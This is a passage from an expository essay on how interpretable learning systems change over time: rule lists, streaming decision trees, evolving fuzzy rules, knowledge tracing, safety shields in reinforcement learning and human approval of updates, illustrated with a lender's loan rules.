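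| 2 | Income at least 3 and tenure at least 1: approve | Income at least 3: approve |
| 3 | Income at least 2 and tenure at least 4: approve | Dropped |
| 4 | Tenure at least 7: approve | Dropped |
| 5 | Anyone else: refuse | Anyone else: refuse |

A reader can work out which applicants each edit affects. Dropping rule 3 changes six combinations from approval to refusal, and dropping rule 4 changes three more. Removing the tenure condition from rule 2 changes one from refusal to approval, the applicant with an income of 3 who has just started a job. The two versions give different decisions only on these ten combinations. The refused applicant, with an income of 2 and a tenure of 5, was previously approved under rule 3. A loan officer can tell her that the lender has dropped that rule, using only the two short lists.

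A rule's position matters as much as its wording. Suppose the lender adds "tenure of 0: refuse" to the old list. The new rule changes nothing if it goes below rule 1, because the lender already refuses everyone with no tenure who reaches that point in the list. If it goes above rule 1, the lender also refuses people with an income of 4 and no tenure.

An edit to the rules can also mislead. Rule 4 decides three of the forty combinations, or 7.5% of applicants, so a program like CORELS keeps it as long as λ is below 0.075. If the share of such applicants falls to 0.9% and λ is 0.01, the program drops the rule because it covers too few people to justify a line. These applicants would then be refused, although they repay as reliably as ever.

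The Rashomon set causes a bigger problem. Rudin notes that when many models are about equally good, a small change in the data can lead a learning program to a completely different one. She also sees a benefit, since experts can choose the model they find easiest to read. But if the lender refits its list from scratch every month, each list may have almost no lines in common with the last, even when most decisions stay the same. To keep the edits small, the program has to revise the existing list.

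### Trees that grow from a stream

The standard program of this kind is the Hoeffding tree, which Domingos and Hulten designed in *Mining High-Speed Data Streams* for cases where there is too much data to store. It reads each example once, updates some counts and discards the example.

1. The tree starts as a single leaf, which predicts the most common outcome so far.
2. Each new case passes down through the tree's tests to a leaf. The leaf counts how often each value of each input has occurred with each outcome.
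3. From these counts, the program calculates how well a test on each input would separate the outcomes.
4. If the best input leads the second best by more than a margin ε, the leaf becomes a test on the best input, with new leaves below it.
5. The new leaves start with empty counts, and the process continues there.

The margin comes from a theorem about averages, the Hoeffding bound:

ε = √(R² ln(1/δ) / 2n).

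Here n is the number of cases that have reached the leaf, R is the range of the measure used to compare the tests, and δ is the risk of a wrong choice that the user will accept. The margin shrinks as n grows, so the tree needs fewer cases to select a test that is clearly better than the others than one that is only slightly better.

A common measure is information gain. Entropy measures how mixed the outcomes in a group are, from 0 bits if they are all the same to 1 bit if they split evenly. A test's information gain is the average fall in entropy when it divides the group. Suppose borrowers repay exactly when version 1 would approve them, all forty combinations are equally common, and the lender learns the outcome for every applicant. Before any test, 70% repay and the entropy is 0.881 bits. The best test on income, "at least 3", lowers it to an average of 0.640, a gain of 0.242. The best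 test on tenure, "at least 7", gains 0.192.

Income therefore leads by 0.05. With two outcomes R is 1, and with δ = 10⁻⁷ the logarithm is 16.12, so the tree has to wait for n = 16.12 / (2 × 0.05²), or about 3,220 cases. The next decision is much quicker. Among applicants with an income of 1 or 2, the best test on tenure, "at least 4", leads the best test on income by 0.44, and 42 cases are enough. (In practice the program checks only at intervals, to save computing.)

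One level further down, among people with an income of 1 or 2 and a tenure of at least 4, the tests "income at least 2" and "tenure at least 7" have exactly the same gain, so the tree could go a very long time without splitting. Domingos and Hulten let the user set a threshold, and once ε falls below it, the tree splits on whichever test has the higher measured gain at that point. Both choices eventually lead to the same decisions, but the trees look different.

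Domingos and Hulten distinguish two kinds of disagreement between trees. Extensional disagreement is the share of cases that two trees decide differently, the measure Δ used earlier for the lender's update. Intensional disagreement is the share that take a different path, whether or not the decision changes. The two trees in the tie have an extensional disagreement of zero and an intensional disagreement of 0.3, because twelve of the forty combinations meet a different test. Someone comparing two versions of a tree would want both numbers, since a large intensional disagreement with a small extensional one means a lot of rereading for little change in behaviour.

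Domingos and Hulten prove that the expected proportion of cases taking different paths through a Hoeffding tree and the tree an ordinary learner would build from unlimited data is at most δ/p. Here δ is the allowed chance of choosing the wrong attribute to split on at a node, and p is the chance that a case reaching a given level of the tree ends in a leaf there. With δ = 10⁻⁷ and p = 0.01, the limit is one case in 100,000. The proof assumes that the data don't drift.

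A log of such a tree is easy to read. Each entry can give the date, the leaf, the test added there, the gains of the two best candidate tests and the number of cases behind them. The plain Hoeffding tree never removes a test, so the entries together describe the current tree's structure. But predictions can change without the structure changing. A leaf predicts the majority outcome among the cases it has counted, so its prediction changes when the majority shifts from repaying to defaulting. Many later versions also put a small statistical model, naive Bayes, in each leaf to improve accuracy. That model changes with every case and doesn't appear in a drawing of the tree. A usable log would also have to record changes in a leaf's prediction, and would be much simpler if the leaves predicted only the majority outcome.

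### How far to trust the bound

The Hoeffding bound applies to averages, and Domingos and Hulten assumed that information gain could be treated as one. De Rosa (2016) explains in *Confidence Decision Trees via Online and Active Learning for Streaming (BIG) Data* that it can't, because entropy is a nonlinear function of the proportions in a leaf. De Rosa also points out an error in the original rule. Both gains being compared are estimates, so the lead should exceed 2ε, which for the lender means about 12,900 cases instead of 3,220.

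The usual repair replaces the Hoeffding bound with McDiarmid's inequality, which covers functions other than averages. With K outcomes and m cases, it puts a larger factor in place of R:

C(K, m) = 6(K log₂ e + log₂ 2m) + 2 log₂ K.

With 3,220 cases and two outcomes, this factor is about 95, whereas R was 1. For a lead of 0.05, the lender would have to wait for more than 100 million cases. De Rosa notes that even then, the inequality limits only how far the estimated gain can be from its own long-run average, which may differ from the true gain. De Rosa derives bounds that also cover this bias. Under the bound for the Gini index, another measure of how mixed a group is, the lender would have to wait for almost 900,000 cases before the first split.

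*Emergent and Unspecified Behaviors in Streaming Decision Trees* (2020) finds a different mismatch. The theorem applies to the mean of repeated measurements, but the standard program uses only the latest difference in gain and sets n to the number of cases. When drift suddenly widens the gap between two tests, the program therefore accepts the new leading test sooner than the theorem justifies. This may be useful when the data are changing.

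Most small lenders will never have 900,000 applicants, so a tree that waited for a valid guarantee might never make its first split. The original margin still works as a rule for how long to wait, but δ is not the probability that an edit was wrong and shouldn't be logged as if it were.

### Replacing a branch

A plain Hoeffding tree copes poorly with drift because it can't replace its old tests. Hulten, Spencer and Domingos (2001), in *Mining time-changing data streams*, developed CVFDT, a version that can. It keeps a window of recent cases, adding each new case to its counts and subtracting the oldest. By default, it checks every 10,000 cases whether each test is still the best for its place in the tree. If another test now looks better, CVFDT starts a new branch with that test while the old branch keeps making the decisions. The new branch learns from 9,000 cases, and CVFDT then compares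 the two branches on the next 1,000. If the new branch is more accurate, it replaces the old one.

In *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams*, Bifet and Gavaldà object that these numbers are guesses about how fast the world changes, and that no fixed guess suits a stream that is stable at some times and changes quickly at others. Their Hoeffding Adaptive Tree puts a change detector in every node. In one version, the detector is ADWIN, described in the previous section. As soon as a detector detects a change, the tree starts growing a replacement branch, which takes over once there is good evidence that it is more accurate.

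Suppose the lender uses such a tree when the layoffs come. Low-income borrowers with long tenures begin to default, and the detectors in that part of the tree signal a change. Since nobody with an income of 1 or 2 now repays, a single leaf that refuses them all replaces the old branch. The income test at the top stays. The log could read, "Among applicants with an income below 3, the test on tenure has gone and the answer is now always refuse." It could also give the accuracy of the old and new branches on the same recent cases, which is evidence for the edit that comparing the two versions alone would not provide. People can read the new branch before it takes over, because it already exists by then.

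The log is less helpful if the change reaches the top of the tree. Replacing the branch at the root replaces the whole model, so the reader has to read the new tree from the start, even though the log gets only one new line.

How often this happens depends on the design. The *Extremely Fast Decision Tree* (2018) splits as soon as the best test is convincingly better than no test at all. For the lender's first split, the gain of 0.242 then only has to exceed ε by itself, which takes about 138 cases instead of 3,220. The program rechecks its choices, by default every 2,000 cases, and when it finds a better test it discards the branch below. Its log would therefore contain many entries that later ones reverse. *Approximating splits for decision trees quickly in sparse data streams* (2026) describes work by Bressan and Sozio that keeps a tree within a set margin of error while reducing how often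 its splits change. Their aim is computational, but fewer changes would also make the tree easier for a reader to follow.

Researchers working on stream trees have recently pursued other goals as well. *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift* (Assis, Barddal and Enembreck, 2026) builds on LAST, a design in which a leaf splits when a detector finds a change in the leaf's errors or mix of outcomes. A log of LAST could record a reason for each split, such as "errors at this leaf rose". Assis and colleagues found that LAST trees are too alike when many of them vote together, because their detectors receive nearly the same data at the start and fire at nearly the same times. Their new trees combine the detectors with regular checks so that the trees in a group differ more. This improves the vote but makes the group harder to read, since every tree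 has a different history and none decides alone.

### Rules that stand alone

In a decision tree, many rules share the tests near the top. A program that learns separate rules can remove one without changing the wording of the others. *Learning Model Rules from High-Speed Data Streams*, by Almeida, Ferreira and Gama, introduced one such program, AMRules, for predicting numbers such as prices. AMRules extends an adaptive version of Very Fast Decision Rules, a program that builds a compact set of rules for classifying cases from a data stream.

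An AMRules rule has conditions and a formula. For example, if income is at least 2 and tenure is at least 4, the expected loss on the loan is a weighted sum of the inputs. The program adds conditions one at a time, looking for the one that best divides the rule's cases into groups with similar outcomes. It uses the Hoeffding bound to determine when there is enough evidence to add it.

AMRules also runs a Page-Hinkley test on each rule to detect when its errors increase. For each new case, the test takes the amount by which the rule's error exceeds its average so far, subtracts a small allowance and adds the result to a running total. It signals a change when the total rises more than a set limit above its lowest point, and AMRules then removes the rule. Suppose a rule's average error has been 0.10, the layoffs raise it to 0.50, the allowance is 0.05 and the limit is 5. Each new case then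 adds about 0.35, so the test signals a change after about 15 cases.

The record is similar to the lender's table of edits. It can show when a rule appeared, when it gained each condition, and when the program removed it and after what run of errors. In *TSK-Streams* (2019), which compares several stream learners, Shaker and Hüllermeier point out that after such removals the rules may no longer correspond to any tree. The record therefore also has to show what happens to the cases that the removed rule used to cover.

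When a rule is removed from an ordered list, its cases simply fall through to the next rule that fits. But AMRules can also treat its rules as an unordered set and average the predictions of all that apply, which Almeida and colleagues preferred because it performed better. Removing a rule then changes the average prediction for every case that other rules also covered. The weights in each formula also shift as new cases come in, even when no rule is added or removed. A reader would need dated copies of the formulas as well as the list of additions and removals.

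### Rules that compete

Learning classifier systems hold many rules and improve them by a process modelled on evolution. In the Michigan style, a single population of rules changes over time, and each rule has its own score. In the Pittsburgh style, whole sets of rules compete, and each set has one score. A Michigan-style system typically works as follows:

1. Matching: the program finds all the rules whose conditions fit the new case and combines their predictions.
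2. Credit: once the outcome is known, it raises or lowers the scores of those rules.
3. Genetic search: it copies high-scoring rules, swaps parts between them, makes small random changes and deletes weak rules to make room.
4. Clearing up: it merges a rule into a broader one that covers all the same cases, and after training it removes rules that add nothing, a step called compaction.

The lender's rule 3 (income at least 2, tenure at least 4) and rule 4 (tenure at least 7) could produce the offspring "tenure at least 4: approve". Under the old repayment pattern, this rule fits 24 of the 40 combinations and is correct for 21 of them. Both parents are correct for every combination they fit, so the offspring would score lower and probably disappear.

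In *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems*, Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022) recommend learning classifier systems for advising factory operators. Their case study is a German plant that makes plastic edging, where operators use eight settings to regulate the pressure of the melted plastic. Each rule has a score that operators can use to judge how far to trust a particular piece of advice, even if the model as a whole is mediocre. The program can also list every training case that shaped a given rule, whereas in a black-box model the whole sample usually influences every weight.

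This list could help explain why the data led the model to change, which the edit alone does not show. If the lender's new refusals came from a batch of loans that a clerk had mislabelled, those loans would be among the cases listed for the new rule, and someone could check them. With version 2's formula, it would not be obvious which loans to check.

Michigan-style systems are hard to read because they often keep far more rules than the problem requires. A complete record of how those rules were created, combined and deleted would be accurate but useless to an operator. Heider and colleagues accept a model that keeps learning as long as it provides a compacted version for making and explaining recommendations. But compaction selects among overlapping rules, so two compacted versions may differ because each kept a different one of two nearly identical rules.

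The same research group has built SupRB, a system whose changes are easier to trace. Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022) tested it on four fixed datasets in *Investigating the Impact of Independent Rule Fitnesses in a Learning Classifier System*. One search discovers rules and adds them to a pool, where they stay unchanged throughout training. A second search selects a small subset of the pool as the model. In the tests, the pool grew by four rules in each of 32 rounds, to 128. A string of ones and zeros records which rules are in use, so comparing the strings of two models from the same pool shows exactly which rules differ. If a lender could carry such a pool over from one update to the next, every edit would consist of switching known rules on or off. But each rule contains a formula fitted to old cases, so leaving it unchanged would keep the record clean at the risk of letting the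 rule go out of date as the world changes, a problem that did not arise with the fixed datasets.

### Rules with soft edges

A rule with the condition "tenure at least 4 years" treats 3.9 years quite differently from 4. Fuzzy rules avoid this by letting a condition hold to a degree between 0 and 1. In the common Takagi-Sugeno-Kang type, each rule pairs such conditions with a formula, and the system averages the formulas' results, giving more weight to rules whose conditions hold more fully.

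Suppose the lender has two such rules: if tenure is long, the score is 12, and if tenure is short, the score is 8. The degree to which a tenure is "long" rises from 0 at two years to 1 at six, along the S-shaped curve that Shaker and Hüllermeier use, and the degree to which it is "short" is 1 minus that value. A tenure of five years is therefore long to the degree 0.875, and the applicant's score is 0.875 × 12 + 0.125 × 8 = 11.5, which is above the cut-off of 10. After the layoffs, the system learns a new curve that starts at four years and ends at eight. Five years is now long only to the degree 0.125, so her score falls to 8.5 and the lender refuses her. Only the meaning of "long" has changed, and both rules read as before, so a useful log has to print the curves beside the words.

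Evolving fuzzy systems change the number of rules as well as their meaning. In many of them, each rule corresponds to a cluster of similar cases. FLEXFIS, for instance, adds a rule when a case lies too far from every existing cluster. Such systems may also merge rules whose clusters now overlap and remove those that rarely apply. A log could record each change and the cluster's centre, such as "new rule for applicants with an income near 1.5 and a tenure near 8". The cluster's boundary is harder to put into words. Shaker and Hüllermeier note that FLEXFIS and a similar program, eTS+, allow tilted clusters, which don't break down into a separate condition for each input. Their own TSK-Streams keeps one soft condition per input and avoids the "or" and "not" that made its predecessor's rules hard to follow.

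To prepare for change, ParaFIS trains two possible successors to every rule, one that forgets old cases slowly and one that forgets them quickly. While the data are stable, the successors' clusters stay close together. When the clusters have moved far enough apart and enough cases support them, the program detects drift and replaces the rule with both successors. A log entry recording the replacement would be unusually informative, because the slow successor describes the longer-term pattern and the fast one describes the recent pattern.

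*Drift anticipation with forgetting to improve evolving fuzzy system* (Leroy, Anquetil and Girard, 2021) extends forgetting to the formulas and shows how far a local edit can spread. Because all the rules contribute to every answer, a drift around one cluster affects the best formula for each of the others. The simpler of the paper's two strategies replaces only the drifting rule and its formula, while the other replaces the formulas of all the rules at once. Under the second strategy, a log that recorded only "rule 2 split into two" would be correct about the rule set but miss most of what had changed.

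## The case for fixed rules around a learning core

The learners in the previous section can rewrite any of their rules, whereas a hybrid system includes some rules that its learner cannot change. People write these fixed rules, and a rule-based component applies them whatever the learner does. The rest of the system can then use whichever learning method predicts best, even if the resulting model isn't readable.

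The lender might set two limits around its model: always approve an income of 4, and never approve an income of 1 with a tenure below 5. A few lines of code check each decision and overrule the model if it breaks a limit. The limits decide 15 of the 40 combinations of income and tenure. Applicants in those groups can know their answer in advance, and nobody has to study the next version of the model to be sure the answer will stay the same.

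Tutoring software uses fixed rules to give a learned model a readable form. In reinforcement learning, they block dangerous actions.

### Four numbers for each skill

In a typical tutoring program, experts list the skills in a subject, label each exercise with the skill it practises, and write the rule for when a pupil moves on. The program learns only how to estimate mastery from a pupil's answers. Corbett and Anderson introduced the standard method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, in 1994, and according to *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026), tutoring systems still use it. The method assumes that a pupil either has mastered a skill or hasn't, and it describes each skill by four probabilities:

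- Prior mastery: the pupil knew the skill before the first exercise.
- Learning rate: a pupil who lacks the skill acquires it during an exercise.
- Guess: a pupil who lacks the skill answers correctly anyway.
- Slip: a pupil who has the skill answers wrongly anyway.

*pyBKT* (2021) presents a software library that estimates the last three from the logs of earlier pupils. After a correct answer, the program revises L, the probability of mastery, in two steps:

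L′ = L × (1 − slip) / [L × (1 − slip) + (1 − L) × guess]

new L = L′ + (1 − L′) × learning rate

Suppose the prior probability of mastery is 0.4, slip is 0.1, guess is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1. A correct answer can come from a pupil who has the skill and doesn't slip (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36) or from one who lacks it and guesses (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12). After a correct answer, the estimate of mastery therefore rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. The pupil may also have learned the skill from the exercise, which raises the estimate to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775.

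Now suppose the publisher refits the model over the summer and the guess probability goes up to 0.3.

| Correct answers in a row | Mastery, guess = 0.2 | Mastery, guess = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.775 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.945 | 0.888 |
| 3 | 0.989 | 0.964 |

If the experts' rule is to move pupils on at 0.9, last year's pupil moved on after two correct answers, while this year's pupil has to do a third exercise. The list of skills and the threshold haven't changed, so a teacher can trace the difference to one number, though that number doesn't show why guessing became easier.

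The fixed form also has a drawback. *Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2025) explains that the standard model assumes pupils never lose a skill and that mastering one skill has no influence on another. Suppose the pupil who reached 0.945 before the holidays has forgotten everything by September. After her first wrong answer, the model gives a 68% probability that she merely slipped, and its new estimate of her mastery is still 0.72. The model's four numbers may become outdated from one school year to the next, and refitting can change them, but it can't make the model account for forgetting.

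Other versions do include forgetting. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* objects that researchers usually judge such added terms by looking at them, without testing whether the data can determine their values. As a result, a parameter called "forgetting" may be easy to understand but not measure forgetting.

### What a neural network gives up

Deep knowledge tracing replaces the four numbers with a recurrent neural network, which carries a long list of numbers, hₜ, from one answer to the next:

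hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ records which skill the pupil practised and whether the answer was right. The network uses hₜ to compute the probability of a correct answer on every skill. *Representation Learning of Auxiliary Concepts for Improved Student Modeling and Exercise Recommendation* (2025) reports that the network typically outperforms the Bayesian model. Complexity may explain less of this advantage than it seems to, since Vie and Kashima (2023), in *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model*, predicted pupils' answers better after simplifying part of the network.

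The experts could still set a threshold for the network's output, such as a 90% chance of a correct answer. But the output doesn't distinguish knowing from guessing, and *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (2022) notes that the network typically contains no explicit representation of what a student knows. If a refit changes a pupil's lesson, the publisher has no guess probability to cite and has to explain the network from outside.

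Some programs go further and let the network choose the exercise. They select the one after which the network predicts the student will give the most correct answers. People still write that rule, but hardly anyone could say in advance which exercise it will select. A compromise, which *StanBKT* (2026) mentions among recent work, is to use a deep network only to estimate the parameters of the Bayesian model. This keeps the structure that experts designed, although nobody can interpret the network that estimates the parameters.

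### Showing pupils the estimate

An open learner model shows pupils the program's current assessment of them, for instance as a bar for each skill. Bayesian knowledge tracing suits such a display because its estimate is already a probability of mastery.

*Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) summarises encouraging but thin evidence on open learner models. An open learner model had a positive effect in an algebra tutor that trained pupils to assess themselves, and a preliminary study of a job-interview coach suggested that it improved users' interview skills. There is also anecdotal evidence about trust, including, oddly, that students trusted a tutor more when they could not change its assessment of them.

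Such a display shows the estimate but not the reasons for it, and an update can confuse pupils. If the publisher applies the new guess probability to stored answers, the bar of a pupil with two correct answers drops from 0.945 to 0.888 overnight. Without a note about the refit, she may think she did something wrong.

Conati and colleagues tested fuller explanations in a tutor that teaches university students an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, which involve finding values that meet a set of restrictions. The tutor uses rules learned from data to decide who gets which hint, but a person wrote the hints. A program sorted 110 earlier users into stronger and weaker learners and extracted 19 rules that distinguished them, such as "frequently resetting the problem" for the weaker group. A designer then wrote nine hints to match. After each action the tutor checks the rules, and if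 a student looks like a weaker learner, it shows the hint with the highest score.

Students in one group could click a button to find out why they had received a hint, how the tutor had classified them and how it had calculated their score. Of 72 participants, 25 never needed a hint, which left 30 with access to explanations and 17 in the control group without it. The researchers excluded six of the 30 because they never opened an explanation. The other 24 achieved 49% of the possible improvement between tests before and after the session, against 45% in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.7). However, these 24 students rated the hints as more helpful than the control group did, trusted them more and were more willing to receive them again.

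The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they said they understood why the hints appeared, which weakens the case that explanations produce understanding. But the study was small, and because it left out the six, it compared students who chose to look at the explanations with a control group that had no such choice. The rules also stayed fixed throughout, so the study can't show whether students would keep trusting the hints after an update made them worse.

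Strong readers found the hints less confusing with the explanations, but weak readers found them more confusing. Bahel et al. (2024) followed up in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* by tailoring the explanations to the student.

### Shields

A reinforcement learning agent may do damage long before it has learned to avoid it. A shield is a program that blocks any action that could lead to breaking a stated condition, both during training and afterwards, while the agent's policy keeps changing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to connect a shield to an agent. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's chosen action if that action is unsafe.

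One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to learn how to save energy. Building the shield takes four steps:

1. People state the condition in a formal logic. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must stay at each new setting for at least three seconds.
2. People describe the environment roughly. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out.
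3. A program treats the environment as an opponent that makes the worst move the description allows. It marks every state that breaks the condition, then every state from which the opponent can force a marked one whatever the agent does, and repeats this until there is nothing left to mark.
4. The shield permits only those actions that are certain to lead to an unmarked state.

The finished shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds at 2 litres a second adds 6 litres, so opening it at 94 could fill the tank to the brim. The program calculated the 93-litre limit from the condition and the description, without anyone writing it in.

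Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the condition holds as long as the real environment fits its description. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the description could then cause a breach. Neither proof depends on how the agent learns, so the operator can retrain the agent every night, or replace it, without checking the condition again. None of the methods in the earlier sections allows this. The shield has to stay on permanently, however, because an agent that has always had one may never have learned to avoid unsafe actions itself.

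A shield can also speed up learning. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated drone to deliver packages while a second drone tried to hit it. The shielded drone never crashed and learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded one needed.

### Shields that allow some risk

Absolute safety is often impossible. A drone in gusty wind always has some chance of hitting a building, so a shield that allowed no risk might ground it. A probabilistic shield allows an action if the safest possible behavior afterward would keep the probability of disaster within the next h steps at or below a limit ε.

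This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the shield doesn't count the risks an agent has already taken. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which a risky action has a 10% chance of disaster each time, and the limit is 10% over four steps. The shield allows the action at every step, since the agent could play safe afterwards. An agent that takes the risk all four times has a 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% chance of disaster. A shield that counted past risks would prevent this, but such shields tend to be overcautious and hard to compute. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that once a shield accepts some risk, it can't keep the strong guarantees of both safety and minimal interference that classical shields have.

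The choice of h matters too. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) simulated a choice between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of accident. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the agent learned to take the rewarding road, and 40% of its trips were unsafe. When the shield looked 100 steps ahead, the length of the road, the agent took the safe road and had no accidents.

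### Changes inside the limits

Fixed rules restrict what a system may do, but they don't show how it has changed within those restrictions. Suppose one version of the tank controller keeps the water near 20 litres and the next keeps it near 80. The shield doesn't intervene in either case, so its log is empty before and after the update. Similarly, the lender's versions 1 and 2 both respect its two limits and disagree only on ten combinations that the limits don't cover, so the refused applicant would learn nothing from reading the limits.

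A count of the shield's interventions gives a rough signal of change. If the shield blocked one action in a hundred last month and blocks one in five now, either the policy or its operating conditions must have changed, but the count alone can't show which.

The shield itself may be unreadable, even though the condition it enforces fits on one line. A shield is usually a huge table of permitted actions, as Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their table for a simulated car on a three-lane highway had 232,216 entries. They converted it into a decision tree with 555 nodes, then split the explanation into levels. A tree of 57 nodes classifies the situation as safe, critical, dangerous or already unsafe. A second tree, with about 45 nodes on average, shows which actions the shield allows in that situation, and a diagram traces how a blocked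 action could end in a collision. Rieder and colleagues measured only the size of the trees and leave a user study for later.

Newer tools may leave the people responsible for a shield knowing less about it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates the description of a small simulated world with a single command, so the user needn't write or even inspect it. This saves a lot of work, but the whole guarantee depends on that description, and possibly nobody has read it.

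### Rules that age

A rule that learning cannot alter also blocks correct updates. The lender could protect the refused applicant with a third limit that requires approving anyone with an income of at least 2 and a tenure of at least 5. Before the layoffs, this costs the lender nothing because everyone in that group repays. Afterwards, those with an income of 2 default. The model learns to refuse them, but the limit forces the lender to approve them anyway.

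A shield goes out of date when its description of the environment does. If a plumber fits a stronger pump that delivers 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring the tank to 102. The shield would still allow this, because its proof assumes the old pump.

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the assumption behind fixed rules fails, using a simulated mine pump. The pump must run after high water, to prevent flooding, and stop after methane appears, to prevent an explosion. The rules were based on the assumption that high water and methane never occur together, but in deployment they did, and the rules then required opposite actions. An agent whose fixed shield enforced both rules succeeded in every training run but failed in every deployment run.

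Their own shield detects events that the description rules out. When one occurs, a program loosens the assumptions to fit it, also loosens the rules if they can no longer all be met, and builds a new shield. Here it changed the first rule to "run the pump after high water unless there is methane", and the agent then succeeded every time. The edit is easy to read, which is an advantage over retraining a network.

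But the researchers counted a run as successful if it satisfied the repaired rules, so the perfect score partly reflects an easier standard. The program had also chosen flooding over an explosion. Most engineers would surely agree, but they might want to make that choice themselves in other conflicts. Georgescu and colleagues prove that any behaviour that satisfied the old rules also satisfies the new ones, so a repair can relax the rules but never tighten them. After several repairs, the rules could be so loose that full compliance would require very little of the system.

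Brorholt and colleagues keep the safety condition fixed and let the system learn how the environment behaves. People supply a map of which states can follow which, and the program estimates the probabilities from experience and computes a new shield every 1,000 episodes. In most of five simulated environments, the agent committed about as few violations during training as it did with a shield that had the true probabilities from the start. In the most hazardous environment, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the final policy was unsafe in 99% of episodes without a shield and in about 4% with the adaptive shield. The agent earned less than half as much reward with the adaptive shield as with the one that had the true probabilities, because uncertainty made the adaptive shield more cautious.

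The limits in this design are less strict than they appear. A cautious shield can prevent the agent from discovering that an action is safe, so Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it explores at random. Each new shield also changes which actions the agent is allowed to take. In three of the environments, the reward fell after a shield update until the policy adapted.

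When such a system behaves differently, an operator has two possible causes to consider, a new policy and a new shield. With saved copies of both the old and new versions, the operator could tell these causes apart by running the old policy under the new shield, and the new policy under the old shield, in the same situation.

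## The case for human correction and approval of updates

The program that repaired the mine pump's safety rules allowed flooding in order to prevent an explosion, without human approval. Advocates of human control want a person to decide what an adaptive system learns and which version goes live.

Hatherley's point that a human expert can answer questions about a change supports human correction and approval. If a lender requires a named person to approve each update, that person has examined version 2, accepted it for a reason and written the reason down. Importance scores and edited rules can show the refused applicant what changed, and the approver can also tell her why the lender wanted the change.

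A person can act at five points, and each gives a different view of the change.

| Point | What the person does | What it shows about the change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Supplies the right answer for selected cases | Which cases went into the update |
| Correcting reasons | Marks something the model should not rely on | What the update is supposed to remove |
| Approval | Compares the old and new versions before release | Which decisions will change, and for whom |
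| Monitoring | Watches the live system and may intervene | That behaviour has changed, often before anyone knows why |
| Rollback | Puts an earlier version back | Whether the update caused the problem |

A person is in the loop if each update must wait for her approval, and on the loop if she monitors a system that continues unless she intervenes.

### Choosing what to label

Labels are expensive when experts have to supply them. In active learning, the program starts with a few labelled cases and a large pool of unlabelled ones. It picks the case whose label should improve the model most, often the one with the least certain prediction. An expert labels that case, and the program refits the model and repeats the process. If a model gives one scan a 51% chance of showing a tumour and another a 98% chance, the program sends the first to the radiologist. The method suits a lender less well,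 because no expert can know in advance whether an applicant will repay.

An expert learns little about a model by labelling examples for it. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) points out that she sees neither the model's reasons nor how her labels change the model when it is updated. She also sees a sample that understates the model's accuracy, because the program picks cases that the model is likely to get wrong.

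### Correcting the reasons

Teso and Kersting therefore propose explanatory interactive learning, in which the expert also sees and corrects the model's reasons:

1. The program picks a case, and the model predicts the answer.
2. An explainer highlights the parts of the case that mattered most to the prediction. Teso and Kersting use LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around that one case.
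3. The expert checks both. If the answer is wrong, she corrects it. If the answer is right but the reason is wrong, she marks the parts that should not have counted.
4. The program refits the model using her corrections, and the cycle repeats.

Ordinary labelling can't correct a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reason, because the label is already correct. One way to correct it is to have an expert mark the part of the case that the model wrongly relied on, then train the model on copies in which that part is changed at random and the label is kept. The model learns from the copies that the marked part doesn't affect the answer. This works with any learner. In a test on pictures of clothing, each training picture had a small patch in one corner whose shade revealed the answer, while in the test pictures the shade was random. A neural network trained without altered copies got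 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the mark into the training objective instead. Their program minimises

L = −Σ y(n,k) log ŷ(n,k) + λ₁ Σ [A(n,d) × ∂/∂x(n,d) Σₖ log ŷ(n,k)]² + λ₂ Σ θ(i)²,

where n runs over the cases, k over the possible answers, d over the inputs and i over the model's weights θ. The first term penalises wrong answers: y(n,k) is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, and ŷ(n,k) is the probability the model gives to each. The middle term penalises wrong reasons. A(n,d) is 1 if the expert has marked input d as irrelevant in case n, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the model's log probabilities would move if that input changed slightly, so the model pays for being sensitive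 to anything the expert has marked. The last term is a standard one that discourages large weights.

Suppose the lender's old files carry a stamp that clerks added when a borrower finished repaying. In those files, everyone with a high income repaid and got a stamp, and nobody with a low income did either. Code a high income as +1 and a low one as −1, and the stamp likewise. A simple model (logistic regression) adds up the weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability of repayment. Three sets of weights fit the old files equally well:

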